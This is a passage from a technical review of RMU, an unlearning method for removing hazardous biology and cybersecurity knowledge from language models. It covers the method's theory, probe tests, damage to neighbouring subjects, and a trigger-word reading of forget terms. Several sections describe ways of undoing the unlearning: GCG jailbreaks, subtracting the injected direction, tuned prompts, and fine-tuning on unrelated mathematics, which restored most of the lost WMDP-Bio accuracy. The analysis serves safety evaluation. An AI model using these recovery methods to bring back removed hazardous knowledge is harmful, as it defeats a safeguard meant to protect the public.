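The logits on forget text are thus a fixed vector plus normally distributed noise. Dang and colleagues conclude that the logits become random, which they interpret as low confidence, and that the model therefore produces wrong or meaningless text. They add that a larger c makes the logits more random, because the variance of c·**u** grows with c².

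That last step treats **u** as random, but **u** is fixed within any one trained model. The variance of c·**u** describes how target vectors differ between training runs. The only random term within a model is **ε**, which shrinks as unlearning becomes more accurate, so the logits approach the same fixed values for every prompt. The theory therefore predicts constant output, which fits the blank lines better than it fits random words.

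The formula also does not imply low confidence, because the fixed vector W g(c·**u**) could give one token a far higher score than the rest. The model would then be very confident in the same wrong token every time.

To test confidence, Dang and colleagues gave the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU versions all 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. Each model generated 30 tokens per question, always choosing the most likely token, and the researchers recorded the highest logit at every step. In the RMU models, these logits were roughly normally distributed, with a narrower spread and a peak at a lower value than in the original.

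The narrowing supports the idea that different prompts now lead to similar scores. The lower peak is weaker evidence of low confidence, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as 5, −3 and −3. The probability of the top token would be a better measure of confidence.

The theory also suggests a check on WMDP results. If the later layers produce nearly the same logits for every question, the model will tend to choose the same letter each time and score about 25%, as long as the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Counting how often the model picks each letter would distinguish this from random guessing, but the papers report only accuracy.

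Dang and colleagues use the same assumption to explain why the jailbreak method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) fails against RMU models. GCG adds a string of tokens to the prompt and repeatedly swaps some of them, using the gradient of the model's loss to find swaps that make a chosen answer more likely. If the activation at layer ℓ is c·**u** whatever the prompt contains, changing a token has no effect on the output and the gradient is close to zero.

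Li and colleagues tried GCG on Yi-34B with one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. It broke through the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, but the RMU model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. This agrees with the theory but doesn't confirm that RMU fully replaces the original content, because adding c·**u** to content that survives would also make gradients through the later layers weaker and less useful, though they would not vanish. Two prompts are also too few to show how often the attack would fail.

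### Noise sensitivity with depth

To explain why deeper targets need a larger c, Dang and colleagues measured how strongly layers react to a disturbance. They take the mean activation on forget text, **ĥ**, add a fixed noise vector **ξ**, and compare the outputs of the layers above with and without the noise:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lVert g(\hat{\mathbf{h}}+\boldsymbol{\xi}) - g(\hat{\mathbf{h}})\rVert^2}{\lVert g(\hat{\mathbf{h}})\rVert^2}$$

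Here g can stop at any chosen layer. If the noise changes an output of length 10 by a vector of length 2, the sensitivity Φ is 2²/10² = 0.04. In the original versions of Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, sensitivity falls with depth. Dang and colleagues infer that a deeper layer needs a larger disturbance to make its output equally random. In one sentence they call for a larger c at both early and late layers, but their argument only makes sense with a smaller c at early ones.

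Part of this fall may occur because the noise vector stays the same size while activations grow longer with depth. If a noise vector of length 3 passes unchanged along the residual stream, the sensitivity is 1 where the activation has length 3 and 0.01 where it has length 30. Scaling the noise to the activation length at each layer would show whether deeper layers are also more robust.

In the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, sensitivity is lowest at layer 8 when noise is added to layer 7's output. Dang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that unlearning minimises sensitivity. A simpler explanation is that layer 8 now receives a long vector along **u**, so the same noise changes the vector's direction less.

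### The formula for c

Dang and colleagues' formula for the best c starts from the change that RMU makes in later layers. They replace the original activation **ĥ** with c·**u** + **ε** and look for the c that makes the change as small as possible relative to the original output. This time J is the Jacobian at **ĥ**. Treating the later layers as linear, they get

$$c^{*} = \frac{(J\mathbf{u})\cdot J(\hat{\mathbf{h}}-\boldsymbol{\epsilon})}{\lVert J\mathbf{u}\rVert^{2}}$$

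The word "small" is a problem because RMU works by disturbing later layers, and this c\* is the length at which c·**u** disturbs them least. At that length, its effect on them is closest to that of the original activation.

Suppose the later layers pass vectors through unchanged and **ε** is negligible. Then c\* is the component of **ĥ** along **u**. If the cosine between them is 0.1, c\* is 0.3 for an activation of length 3 and 3 for one of length 30. In this case c\* can never exceed the activation's length, which conflicts with the same paper's experiments, where RMU worked when c was greater than that length.

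Dang and colleagues found that the unlearned model's forget activations align more closely with **u** as c increases. This follows directly from adding a longer vector along **u**, which turns the activation further toward **u**. They also use the formula to explain the alignment, but **ĥ** in the formula is the original activation, whose angle with **u** doesn't depend on c.

Some of the theory can be kept by reversing the aim. With **ε** negligible, the squared change in later layers is

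$$\lVert J(c\mathbf{u} - \hat{\mathbf{h}})\rVert^{2} = \lVert J\mathbf{u}\rVert^{2}(c - c^{*})^{2} + \text{a term that does not depend on } c$$

The disturbance therefore grows as c moves away from c\*. To cause the same relative change at a deeper layer, c has to grow in proportion to ‖J**ĥ**‖/‖J**u**‖. If the later layers scale both vectors by about the same factor, this ratio is about the activation's length, which Adaptive RMU uses to set its target.

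The linear approximation supports scaling c with depth, but it can't predict the best multiple because it holds only for small changes, and RMU's change is often several times longer than the activation itself. In the linear formula the disturbance grows without limit, but in a real model normalisation caps it. Raising c from 5 to 10 times the activation's length lowers the strength of the original content only from 20% to 10%, and a longer target also makes it harder to preserve the model's behaviour on the retain text.

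### What later layers can still tell apart

*Forget What Comes Next* describes the problem in terms of statistical dependence. Its own method, PINT, makes the final-layer activation before each forget token as uninformative as possible about that token. PINT measures the dependence between the two with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which, with suitable settings, is zero exactly when two variables are independent.

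The paper's example is an invented author from the TOFU benchmark whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If RMU moves every forget token to c·**u**, later layers receive the same vector for both parents, so the model has to give the same answer about their jobs. Independence is a weaker requirement. After PINT, the model called the father an actor and the mother a professor of literature. Both answers are wrong, but the model can still distinguish between the parents.

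The paper also proves that a small RMU loss implies a small HSIC. In simplified form,

$$\text{HSIC} \le L_k^2 \cdot p_{\max} \cdot \text{mean}\,\lVert \mathbf{z} - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^{2}$$

Here **z** is an activation on forget text, p_max is the share of the most common token in the batch, and L_k depends on how HSIC compares activations. If every **z** reaches the target, the right side is zero and the activations contain no information about the next token.

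This result applies to activations at the final layer, while RMU normally sets its target much earlier. By the argument about identical inputs, exact collapse at layer 7 would persist to the last layer, except where attention reads undisturbed positions. Near-collapse might not persist, because the layers in between can magnify small differences between tokens. The bound is also of little use when the remainders stay long, as they would if RMU mostly adds a vector, because the loss then stays large.

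RMU can remove knowledge it is meant to keep. In a test called bioS, researchers taught Llama-3.2-1B the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping their majors. RMU and PINT both lowered accuracy on occupations to about 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing. RMU also cut accuracy on majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%. Tuning RMU's layer and other settings did not close the gap.

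We would expect this if later layers can no longer distinguish between facts about the same person. It does not prove that the activations collapsed, because neurons that respond to a name may be active for both kinds of question, and pushing along **u** through them would damage both.

The effect on later layers depends on the target direction. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaces RMU's random vector with a direction that the researchers associate with truthfulness. On Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, unlearning still worked, and the models also scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Later layers evidently process this direction as meaningful content.

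That limits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that RMU maps the original features to pure noise, but it is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that the length of the target, more than its direction, produces forgetting. The length may determine how much the model forgets, while the direction affects what it does instead. The gain on TruthfulQA, which isn't forget text, also suggests that some of the push reaches ordinary questions.

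### What is missing for other target layers

No published study appears to have traced the disturbance through later layers for several target layers. Dang and colleagues logged activation lengths during training for several values of ℓ, but only at the target layer. Wang and colleagues compared three target layers using gradients but did not examine activations in later layers. Xiao and colleagues examined MLP activations across all layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that unlearning mostly changes the leading principal components. However, they pooled the layers, and their main result is for gradient ascent, though they report the same pattern for other losses.

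A useful experiment would train one model with targets at, say, layers 7, 14, 21 and 28, setting c to the same multiple of the activation length at each. At every layer from ℓ upward, and on both forget and retain text, it would record:

| Measurement | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Cosine with the original model's activation | How far the disturbance travels, and whether it fades |
| Component along **u** and length of the remainder | Whether training replaced the content or added to it |
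| Cosine between tokens in the same passage | Whether attention can still tell positions apart |
| Probability of the top token and choice of letter | Whether the output is uncertain or merely constant |

If forgetting happens because later layers process the altered activations incorrectly, it should weaken as ℓ approaches the top of the model, since fewer layers remain to process them. At the last layer, adding c·**u** shifts each token's logit by an amount that doesn't depend on the question, and normalisation scales the rest of each logit down by the same factor. Much of the original ranking of answers could therefore survive.

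The Adaptive RMU sweeps fit this prediction, since targeting layer 31 left the biology scores almost unchanged. But the result would be the same if 500 training steps were too few to reach such a distant target. Logging the component along **u** would show which explanation is right.

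## Testing how much of the forgetting the disturbance explains

An RMU model can score near 25% on WMDP for two reasons. The unchanged layers above the target may still be able to produce the right answer but fail because of the disturbed input they receive, or training may have damaged something in the updated layers that the answer depends on. To tell these apart, researchers run the RMU model without the disturbance and check whether the right answers return.

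### The 2024 test on Zephyr-7B

Arditi and Chughtai ran this test informally on the released Zephyr-7B over a few days in 2024. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) summarises their account of RMU, in which the model detects a harmful prompt and then adds a large vector that overwrites the contents of the residual stream.

Comparing the RMU model with the original gave one estimate of the injected direction for biology and another for cybersecurity. When the RMU model was run without those two directions, its activations moved back toward the original ones and its text became coherent. It had previously answered the influenza question with blank lines. Now it answered in a proper sentence, but wrongly stated that no mutation giving resistance to the drug was known.

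They measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

$$\text{share returned} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{RMU}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{RMU}}}$$

Here A is accuracy on WMDP, and "removed" refers to the RMU model without the injected direction. The share was about 71% for biology and 45% for cybersecurity. Based on Li and colleagues' published scores, removing the direction would have raised biology accuracy from 31.2% to about 54%, compared with 63.7% in the original model. Cybersecurity accuracy would have risen from 28.2% to about 35%, compared with 44.0% in the original model.

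Arditi and Chughtai call the part that returned "shallow" unlearning and the rest "deep". The sampling errors on the two shares are roughly 5 and 8 percentage points, so the difference between the subjects is probably real, but Arditi and Chughtai don't explain it.

### Two informal repeats

duahaulaplanh (2026), in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*, repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B for an undergraduate thesis, using a single direction averaged from the biology and cybersecurity ones. In another informal project from 2026, a researcher compared six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two of them made with RMU or a variant of it. Neither piece of work has the standing of a reviewed paper, but both included controls.

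| RMU model | Share of lost WMDP-Bio accuracy returned | Share of lost WMDP-Cyber accuracy returned |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.2% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 57% | not tested |

In Gemma-2-2B, removing a random direction orthogonal to the one RMU injected recovered almost nothing. The control directions in the Llama comparison gave the same result, and MMLU accuracy stayed flat. The recovery is therefore specific to the injected direction.

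duahaulaplanh also found that the biology and cybersecurity directions had a cosine above 0.8 at many layers, and concluded that RMU relies on one mechanism shared by both subjects. This is weak evidence, because two of RMU's all-positive target vectors already have a cosine of about 0.75 when the program draws them independently. If the run drew a separate vector for each subject, most of the similarity comes from how the program generates random numbers.

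Averaging the two directions may also make the shares for Gemma-2-2B too low. With a cosine of 0.8 between them, each direction is about 18 degrees from the average, so removing the average leaves about 32% of each push in place.

In the Llama comparison, the variant ILU-RMU regained 61% of its lost accuracy, close to the figure for plain RMU. A model trained with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats forget text as a dispreferred answer, regained 64%, but it wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so its multiple-choice score gives little evidence of what it knows. A fourth method, IDK-AP, regained only 19%.

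The same researcher tested whether the ILU-RMU model still has the knowledge but refuses to use it. Removing the direction that controls refusal cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but WMDP-Bio accuracy did not recover, so for that model at least, refusal and forgetting are separate mechanisms.

### What the "deep" part might be

Arditi and Chughtai suggest that the deep part of the forgetting comes from neurons that no longer contribute what they did in the original model. Training changes the output of neurons that are active on forget text, and those neurons presumably helped the original model with the same subject. Once training has turned their output toward the injected direction, removing that direction would not restore their old contribution. Arditi and Chughtai's preliminary checks of this hypothesis were inconclusive.

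The hypothesis needs a refinement. Write **w** for a neuron's original output column, **v** for the injected direction as a unit vector, s for how far training moved the column along **v**, and **e** for any change at right angles to it. After training the column is

$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} + s\,\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{e}$$

Removing **v** from the activations deletes s**v**, however large s is, along with the part of **w** that already lay along **v**. If **e** were zero, the neuron would recover nearly all of its old function. Bending a column toward the injected direction therefore causes lasting damage only if training also changes the rest of the column.

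The columns probably don't move exactly along one line, because the gradient contains the activation as well as the target, and AdamW rescales each entry separately. Nobody seems to have measured how large **e** is in a released RMU model, although comparing its weights with the original model's would show this directly.

Work on Gemma-2-2B gives some support to the idea that topic neurons produce the push. duahaulaplanh used a sparse autoencoder to find which features contribute to the injected direction. In the original model these were generic features, such as those for programming terms and statistical language. In the RMU model they included features for infectious diseases and medical imaging, as we would expect if training recruits neurons that already respond to the subject.

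A few biology features still contributed after the direction was removed. Removing the strongest of them as well raised biology accuracy from 50.6% to 51.7%, a change within sampling error. The gain was not specific to biology, since cybersecurity accuracy rose by 1.6 points and MMLU accuracy by 0.7. duahaulaplanh acknowledges that the deep part in this model remains unexplained.

"Deep" unlearning is whatever forgetting the test fails to reverse. Some of it could be lost knowledge and some could be disturbance that a single average direction doesn't capture, since the push may vary between tokens and prompts. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) reports that a fuller test on an RMU model recovered nearly all of the lost biology accuracy, so the 29% that Arditi and Chughtai attribute to deep unlearning is probably an overestimate.

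### Whether the disturbance is enough by itself

Removing the direction shows how much forgetting depends on the disturbance, but not how much forgetting the disturbance would cause alone. The closest evidence on that comes from *Beyond Forgetting*, which trained models toward the same kind of target as the Random Steering Vector variant, the original activation plus a random vector. The loss penalises any change other than the added vector.

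WMDP accuracy still fell from 54.4% to 25.6% in Zephyr-7B and from 55.7% to 25.5% in Mistral-7B, while MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 and 6.0 points respectively. So training a model only to add a disturbance is enough to reduce WMDP accuracy to about chance. However, the weight changes might have damaged some neurons, since the loss constrains activations at one layer and not the weights.

The same paper also describes models trained to delete the component of forget activations along a random vector, the opposite of adding one. WMDP accuracy fell by only 4 to 5 points in the two models. Losing one arbitrary direction evidently does a model little harm, so the removal test itself probably does only slight damage to the answers it is meant to recover.

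A related method suggests that large disturbances do not all have the same effect. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* uses an autoencoder's features to detect forbidden text, then adds those features' own vectors to the residual stream. Replacing them with random vectors substantially reduced forgetting and raised the model's general prediction loss. RMU, however, works with a random vector. This may be because RMU trains the model's weights to produce the disturbance, but no one appears to have tested this.

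### Why linear probes found almost nothing

Li and colleagues used a different test and reached the opposite conclusion, that RMU alters the model substantially rather than merely hiding information. They trained linear probes on half of the WMDP questions to read the correct option (A to D) from the activations at every layer of the RMU models, then evaluated the probes on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing.

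Both results can be true because the tests measure different things. A probe can find an answer only if the model has already computed it. At the output of layer 7, even the original Zephyr-7B has probably not yet computed which option is right. Layers 8 to 31 would normally do that, but in the RMU model they receive disturbed input and never compute the answer, so the probe finds nothing even though those layers are intact. When the injected direction is absent, the same layers can compute many of the answers again.

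The push alone would not stop a probe from finding the correct answer. It adds roughly the same vector to every question's activation, which shifts each option's score by a constant that a classifier can learn to subtract. The probe results rule out the possibility that the model computes the correct answer internally but fails to output it.

The probes may also miss knowledge that is present, because they have few examples to learn from. Half of WMDP-Bio is about 636 questions, while each activation in Zephyr-7B has 4,096 entries, so a linear classifier can usually fit its training questions perfectly without learning anything that carries over to new ones. The same probes need to be run on the original model for comparison, because a poor score at a layer of the RMU model is informative only where the original model scores well at that layer.

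Li and colleagues suspected that RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it, so as well as using the probes, they tested whether further training could bring the knowledge back.

### Recovery by further training

For that test, Li and colleagues used Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-7B, because chat training had made Zephyr hard to fine-tune on plain text. They used the first version of RMU to unlearn cybersecurity, then trained the model on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss levelled off. Accuracy on WMDP-Cyber recovered, so they conclude that RMU does not protect openly released models, whose users can retrain them.

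The result is hard to interpret as a measure of what knowledge survived, because the forget set contains that knowledge and a model that had lost it could have relearned it from the text. Distinguishing surviving knowledge from relearned knowledge requires a training set from which the model cannot learn the answers.

Xiao and colleagues came closer to this by splitting the facts to be forgotten into two groups that shared as little information as possible. They unlearned both groups in Llama-3.1-8B, retrained the model on the larger group (80% of the facts), and measured its accuracy on the remaining 20%.

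| Subject | Original model | After RMU | After retraining on other facts | Share of loss returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |

RMU had also damaged these models' general ability, most of all in the biology run, where MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 45.5%. Some of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from restored general ability.

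Retraining on unrelated text gives stronger evidence. In the informal comparison of Llama-3-8B-Instruct models, fine-tuning the RMU model on school mathematics problems raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 28.1% to 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. MMLU accuracy fell from 62.5% to 59.2%, so a general improvement does not explain the gain. The mathematics problems contain no virology, so most of the biology knowledge was very likely still in the weights.

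Why would unrelated training undo RMU? Unlearning mainly changes the leading principal components of the activations, and Xiao and colleagues argue that retraining reverses these first. For a component with variance σ², after T steps of retraining, the fraction reversed is approximately

$$1 - e^{-k\sigma^2 T}$$

where k is a constant. If enough steps have passed to reverse 90% of the change along one component, a component with a hundredth of the variance has recovered by only about 2%. In their measurements, the leading components often recovered by more than 90%.

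This explanation fits RMU less well than methods without a random target, because there is no particular reason for a random direction to coincide with the components where the original activations vary most. A simpler explanation may be that retraining doesn't have to remove the whole push. Shortening the injected vector from five times the activation's length to the same length would raise the original content from 20% to 71% of its usual strength, but nobody appears to have checked whether this happens during retraining.

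### When the test teaches the model

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some recovery tests add knowledge to the model and then count it as knowledge the model already had. They think current tests may overstate unlearning as well as understate it.

To show the problem with retraining, Feng and colleagues used Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark existed and so cannot have known its invented authors. Training the model on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors significantly improved its answers to other questions in the set. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the benchmark, but the cause may be more ordinary. The set has ten questions about each author, so if the split separated questions rather than authors, the training questions could have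 taught the model something about people in the test.

Feng and colleagues make a similar point about attacks that search for a special prompt. An earlier attack on an RMU model had reached nearly 55% on WMDP-Bio with a 100-token prompt. They estimate that storing the answers behind such a score would take about 1,430 bits, while 100 tokens can hold about 1,500. By that estimate, a prompt of this length could hold the answers, but the attackers had tuned theirs on fewer than ten questions, so it could not simply have stored the answers to the other 1,200 or more.

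Their experiment is better evidence. They tuned a prompt on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that had memorised the WMDP-Bio test, then gave the prompt to the ordinary model, which had never been unlearned. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A higher score after an attack therefore doesn't prove that the gain comes from knowledge that unlearning had hidden.

The injected-direction test is less open to this objection. Its direction is computed from average differences between two models' activations, without using the correct answers. The same vector is also used for every question in a subject, so it can hardly indicate that one question's answer is B and another's is D. The random-direction controls also weaken the objection. Mathematics fine-tuning avoids it because the training data are unrelated to the test.

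Feng and colleagues also criticize multiple-choice accuracy for depending on how the tester reads off the answer, and this criticism does apply to the direction test. After a prompt attack on an unlearned Zephyr-7B, they measured 53.9% on WMDP-Bio when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when they judged the text the model generated. The 71% and 45% for Zephyr-7B come from comparing letter probabilities.

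In the Llama comparison, the researcher removed the injected direction from the RMU model and read a small sample of its explanations for questions where its answer had changed. In 40%, the reasoning supported the correct answer. In 23%, the model picked the correct option without any supporting text, and in 37% the explanation contradicted the choice or made no sense. Even on questions that the RMU model had answered correctly all along, 37% of explanations were contradictory, compared with about 7% for the original model. The recovered share would be smaller if it counted only answers with sound explanations, but the sample is too small to estimate by how much.

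Feng and colleagues recommend that testers limit and disclose how much information a test can add, and check several answer formats. The ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch without the forget set. If it gains as much from a recovery test as the unlearned model does, the gain comes from information supplied by the test. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that such retraining is infeasible for large models, so evaluators still rely on indirect measures rather than verifying that the representations are gone. The comparison is feasible with small models and invented facts, as in Kaleem's experiments.

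### Whether the share depends on the target layer

No published test of the injected direction appears to have varied ℓ within one model. Zephyr-7B used layer 7, and the work on Gemma-2-2B located its direction at layer 9. The Llama comparison used an existing RMU model without giving its target layer. The share was 57% for Llama and 74% for Gemma, but the models, the coefficients and the methods of estimating the direction also differed, so these figures don't show how depth affects the share.

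A proper test would start by filling in all four combinations of weights and disturbance. For Zephyr-7B on biology, three are known, one of them approximately:

| | Without the injected direction | With the injected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 63.7% | not measured |
| RMU weights | about 54% | 31.2% |

The missing figure comes from adding the injected vector to the original model's activations on forget text, at the length it has in the RMU model. If accuracy fell to about 31%, the disturbance would be enough to cause all of the forgetting, and the remaining weight damage would lower accuracy only once the disturbance was removed. If accuracy fell only to, say, 45%, the weight changes would matter even while the disturbance was present. The removal test can't distinguish these cases, so its 71% is only one of two reasonable answers to how much of the forgetting the disturbance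 explains.

The experiment would then repeat all four measurements with ℓ at 7, 14, 21 and 28 in a model with 32 layers, using at least three random seeds at each. The coefficient should be tuned separately for each layer so that every run produces similar forgetting and a similar drop in MMLU accuracy. Otherwise, the forgetting at late layers may be so small that the share is mostly sampling noise. In the Adaptive RMU sweep, targeting layer 25 of Llama-3-8B lowered biology accuracy by only 1.6 points.

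Each run also needs its own estimate of the injected direction and a random direction as a control. Scoring both the answer letters and the generated text would show whether the model had regained the knowledge or only the ability to choose the right letter.

Under the neuron hypothesis, lasting damage comes from overwriting neurons that stored or retrieved facts. If so, the shallow share should depend on ℓ and be smallest where the updated layers did most of the storing and retrieving in the original model. Moving ℓ also moves the update window, so a second set of runs should keep the target at layer 14 and update layers 5 to 7 in one case and 12 to 14 in the other. Any difference between those two runs would come from which weights were updated.

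## Checking for damage to text that should be unaffected

The injected direction that causes much of RMU's forgetting can also appear in the model's activations on harmless text, such as a question about vaccines or a chat request. Overall MMLU accuracy, the usual test of retained ability, often misses this damage.

### How the push reaches other text

Consider the MLP of the target layer alone. On any token, the push that training has added along **u** is

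$$\text{push} = \sum_j a_j\,s_j$$

where a_j is the activity of neuron j on that token and s_j is how far training moved the neuron's output column along **u**. RMU drives this sum toward c on forget text and toward zero on Wikitext. Nothing in the loss controls its value on other text.

A question about how vaccines work shares vocabulary with a paper on viral engineering, so it activates some of the same neurons. Suppose the question receives half the full push of 6.5, or 3.25, and its activation has length 3. The original content then reaches the next layer at 68% of its usual strength, compared with 42% under the full push. With a tenth of the push, it would arrive at 98%. We therefore expect the damage to fade gradually with distance from the forbidden subject.

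RMU may damage two other kinds of text. One is an unrelated question that contains a single forbidden word, because attention can carry the disturbed vector at that word to the position where the model picks its answer. The other is text unlike Wikipedia, such as dialogue or code, which may activate neurons that the retain term does not protect.

### Losses on neighbouring subjects

MMLU covers 57 subjects, and three of them border on what Li and colleagues removed from Zephyr-7B:

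| MMLU subject | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| Computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| College biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| All subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |

The computer security test has only 100 questions, so its sampling error is about 5 points, but a fall of 20 points is too large to be due to chance. The fall in college biology is seven questions out of 144 and might be due to chance.

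If every subject counts equally, these three losses account for 0.9 points of the 1.0-point fall in MMLU. A model could drop from 60% to guessing on one subject and lose only 0.6 points overall.

Li and colleagues intended some of this loss. They wanted to remove expert-level virology, such as methods for reconstructing viruses, and keep general biology. They also accept that unlearning dual-use knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers, and suggest that developers give approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access to the original model. Still, a model that falls to chance on a general virology test has lost much more than expert techniques.

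Other models lost far more accuracy on college biology than Zephyr-7B did. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* reports that after RMU at layer 7, Llama-3-8B scored 34.7% on the subject and Mistral-7B scored 25.0%. On computer security, they scored 29.0% and 33.0%. These losses don't show in their overall MMLU scores, which were 60.3% and 58.2%. The paper doesn't list the original subject scores, but a more robust version of the unlearned Llama model scored 60.4% on college biology, so the original model probably did well on the subject.

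Mistral-7B is the base model of Zephyr-7B, and both runs used ℓ = 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1,200, but one model scored 25.0% on college biology and the other 63.2%. A good result on neighbouring subjects may not hold for another model, even a closely related one with the same settings.

The same paper reports an attempt to make a Llama-2-7B model, fine-tuned on BBC news articles, forget some of the articles and keep others. The retain set was Wikitext and the target layer was again 7. The scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the model's answers to questions about the articles match the correct ones.

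| c | Articles to forget | Articles to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.5 | 55.0 |
| 120 | 64.1 | 55.8 |
| 130 | 56.2 | 49.0 |
| 140 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| 150 | 13.7 | 18.0 |

No value of c made the model forget one group of articles without also forgetting the other. This case is hard because the two groups share a style and many topics, and Wikitext doesn't closely resemble either.

### Forget words as triggers

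In a backdoor attack, someone trains a model on poisoned examples so that a trigger word sets off a planted behaviour. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness* argues that RMU does this unintentionally. The forget set corresponds to the poisoned examples, words from it become triggers, and the activation c·**u** is the planted response. The retain term acts as the defence. If this account is right, the model should fail on ordinary questions that contain a word from the forget set.

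The researchers tested this prediction with a method from Thaker and colleagues (2025). In each MMLU question, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. A question about the facial nerve, for example, would list the virus among its four answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with WMDP averaged over biology and cybersecurity. "Noise" refers to the remedy described below.

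| Model | Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with forget word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| | RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| | RMU with noise | 29.8 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| | Adaptive RMU (β = 3) | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 |
| | Adaptive RMU with noise | 30.0 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 31.4 | 60.3 | 34.4 |
| | RMU with noise | 34.6 | 60.2 | 47.3 |
| Mistral-7B | RMU | 31.7 | 58.2 | 27.2 |
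| | RMU with noise | 31.7 | 58.6 | 42.2 |

The original Zephyr-7B does slightly better on the altered questions, probably because one wrong option is now easy to rule out. After RMU, the model scores 12.5 points lower than the original. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B do much worse, and Mistral-7B is close to guessing. Some methods that train on the model's outputs are even more fragile. NPO, combined with a term that preserves output probabilities, leaves Zephyr-7B at 29.4%.

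A second experiment partly addresses whether an unlearned model might do worse on questions with any absurd option, even one from outside the forget set. The researchers inserted two-word phrases from the forget set and compared those closest in meaning to their source document with those furthest from it. The closest phrases did the most harm, as the trigger account predicts. Longer phrases also did more harm. Zephyr-7B's accuracy after RMU was 52.7% with two-word phrases and 41.8% with sixteen-word ones. A phrase from outside the forget set would be a cleaner control.

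Tests without forget words don't detect the damage. On eight other benchmarks, including tests of common sense, school science and reading comprehension, RMU changed Zephyr-7B's scores by less than 1 point.

The researchers also varied c and β, and larger values lowered accuracy on the altered questions. They recommend early target layers for robustness because deeper layers need a larger c, but they ran RMU only at layer 7. Activations also have larger norms at deeper layers, so a larger c there might do no more harm than a smaller c does at layer 7.

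### Adding random noise during training

Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, changes the retain term. At each step the program adds a random vector **δ** to the frozen copy's activation on retain text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left\lVert \mathbf{h}(x_r) - \left(\mathbf{h}^0(x_r) + \boldsymbol{\delta}\right)\right\rVert_2^2, \qquad \boldsymbol{\delta}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\nu I)$$

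On Zephyr-7B, the noise recovered 5.0 of the 12.5 points that RMU had lost on the altered questions, and 13.3 of the 16.5 that Adaptive RMU had lost. Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways of preventing overfitting, each recovered about 2 points for RMU but made Adaptive RMU worse. The noise did not help plain RMU with the longer inserted phrases at any length from two to sixteen words.

The noise also weakens unlearning slightly. WMDP accuracy rose by 1.6 points in Zephyr-7B and 3.2 in Llama-3-8B. Models trained with noise also regained the unlearned knowledge faster when the researchers retrained them on forget text.

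The paper's theory estimates the probability that the noise cancels the harm a forget word does to the model's loss:

$$P \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\left(1+\frac{\lVert\mathbf{g}'\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}\right)^{-1}\right]$$

Here η is the variance of the disturbance that the word causes, and **g** and **g**′ are the gradients of the loss without and with the word. If η = ν and the gradients have equal length, P is about 0.35. As the noise grows, P approaches one half, but only because very strong noise would outweigh the word's effect and leave the loss equally likely to rise or fall. The derivation assumes that noise is present when the model answers, although the method adds it only during training.

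A simpler explanation, based on the loss, is that some of the benefit may come from gentler unlearning. The gradient of the retain term is linear in **δ**, which averages to zero, so the noise doesn't change the average direction of training. It does make individual updates more erratic, and the optimiser responds to larger gradients by taking relatively smaller steps. Gentler unlearning would also fit the higher WMDP scores. A run with a slightly smaller c and the same WMDP accuracy would test this, but the researchers report no such comparison.

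Anyone copying the setting for RMU, ν = 0.03, should check whether the code uses it as a variance or a standard deviation. In Zephyr-7B, a variance of 0.03 gives a noise vector of length about 11, which is longer than the target vector, while a standard deviation of 0.03 gives a length of about 1.9.

For RMU, the researchers added noise only at layer 7. For methods that train on outputs, they tried adding noise at each layer in turn, at groups of early, middle and late layers, and at all layers together. They found no consistent pattern across those methods, so the results don't help in choosing RMU's target layer.

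### A target vector with a meaning

*Beyond Forgetting* tests several concept directions as targets, including one for truthfulness. To find each direction, the researchers write two sets of prompts that differ in the concept, such as true and false answers, and train a linear classifier to separate the original model's activations on the two sets at the target layer. The direction is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1.

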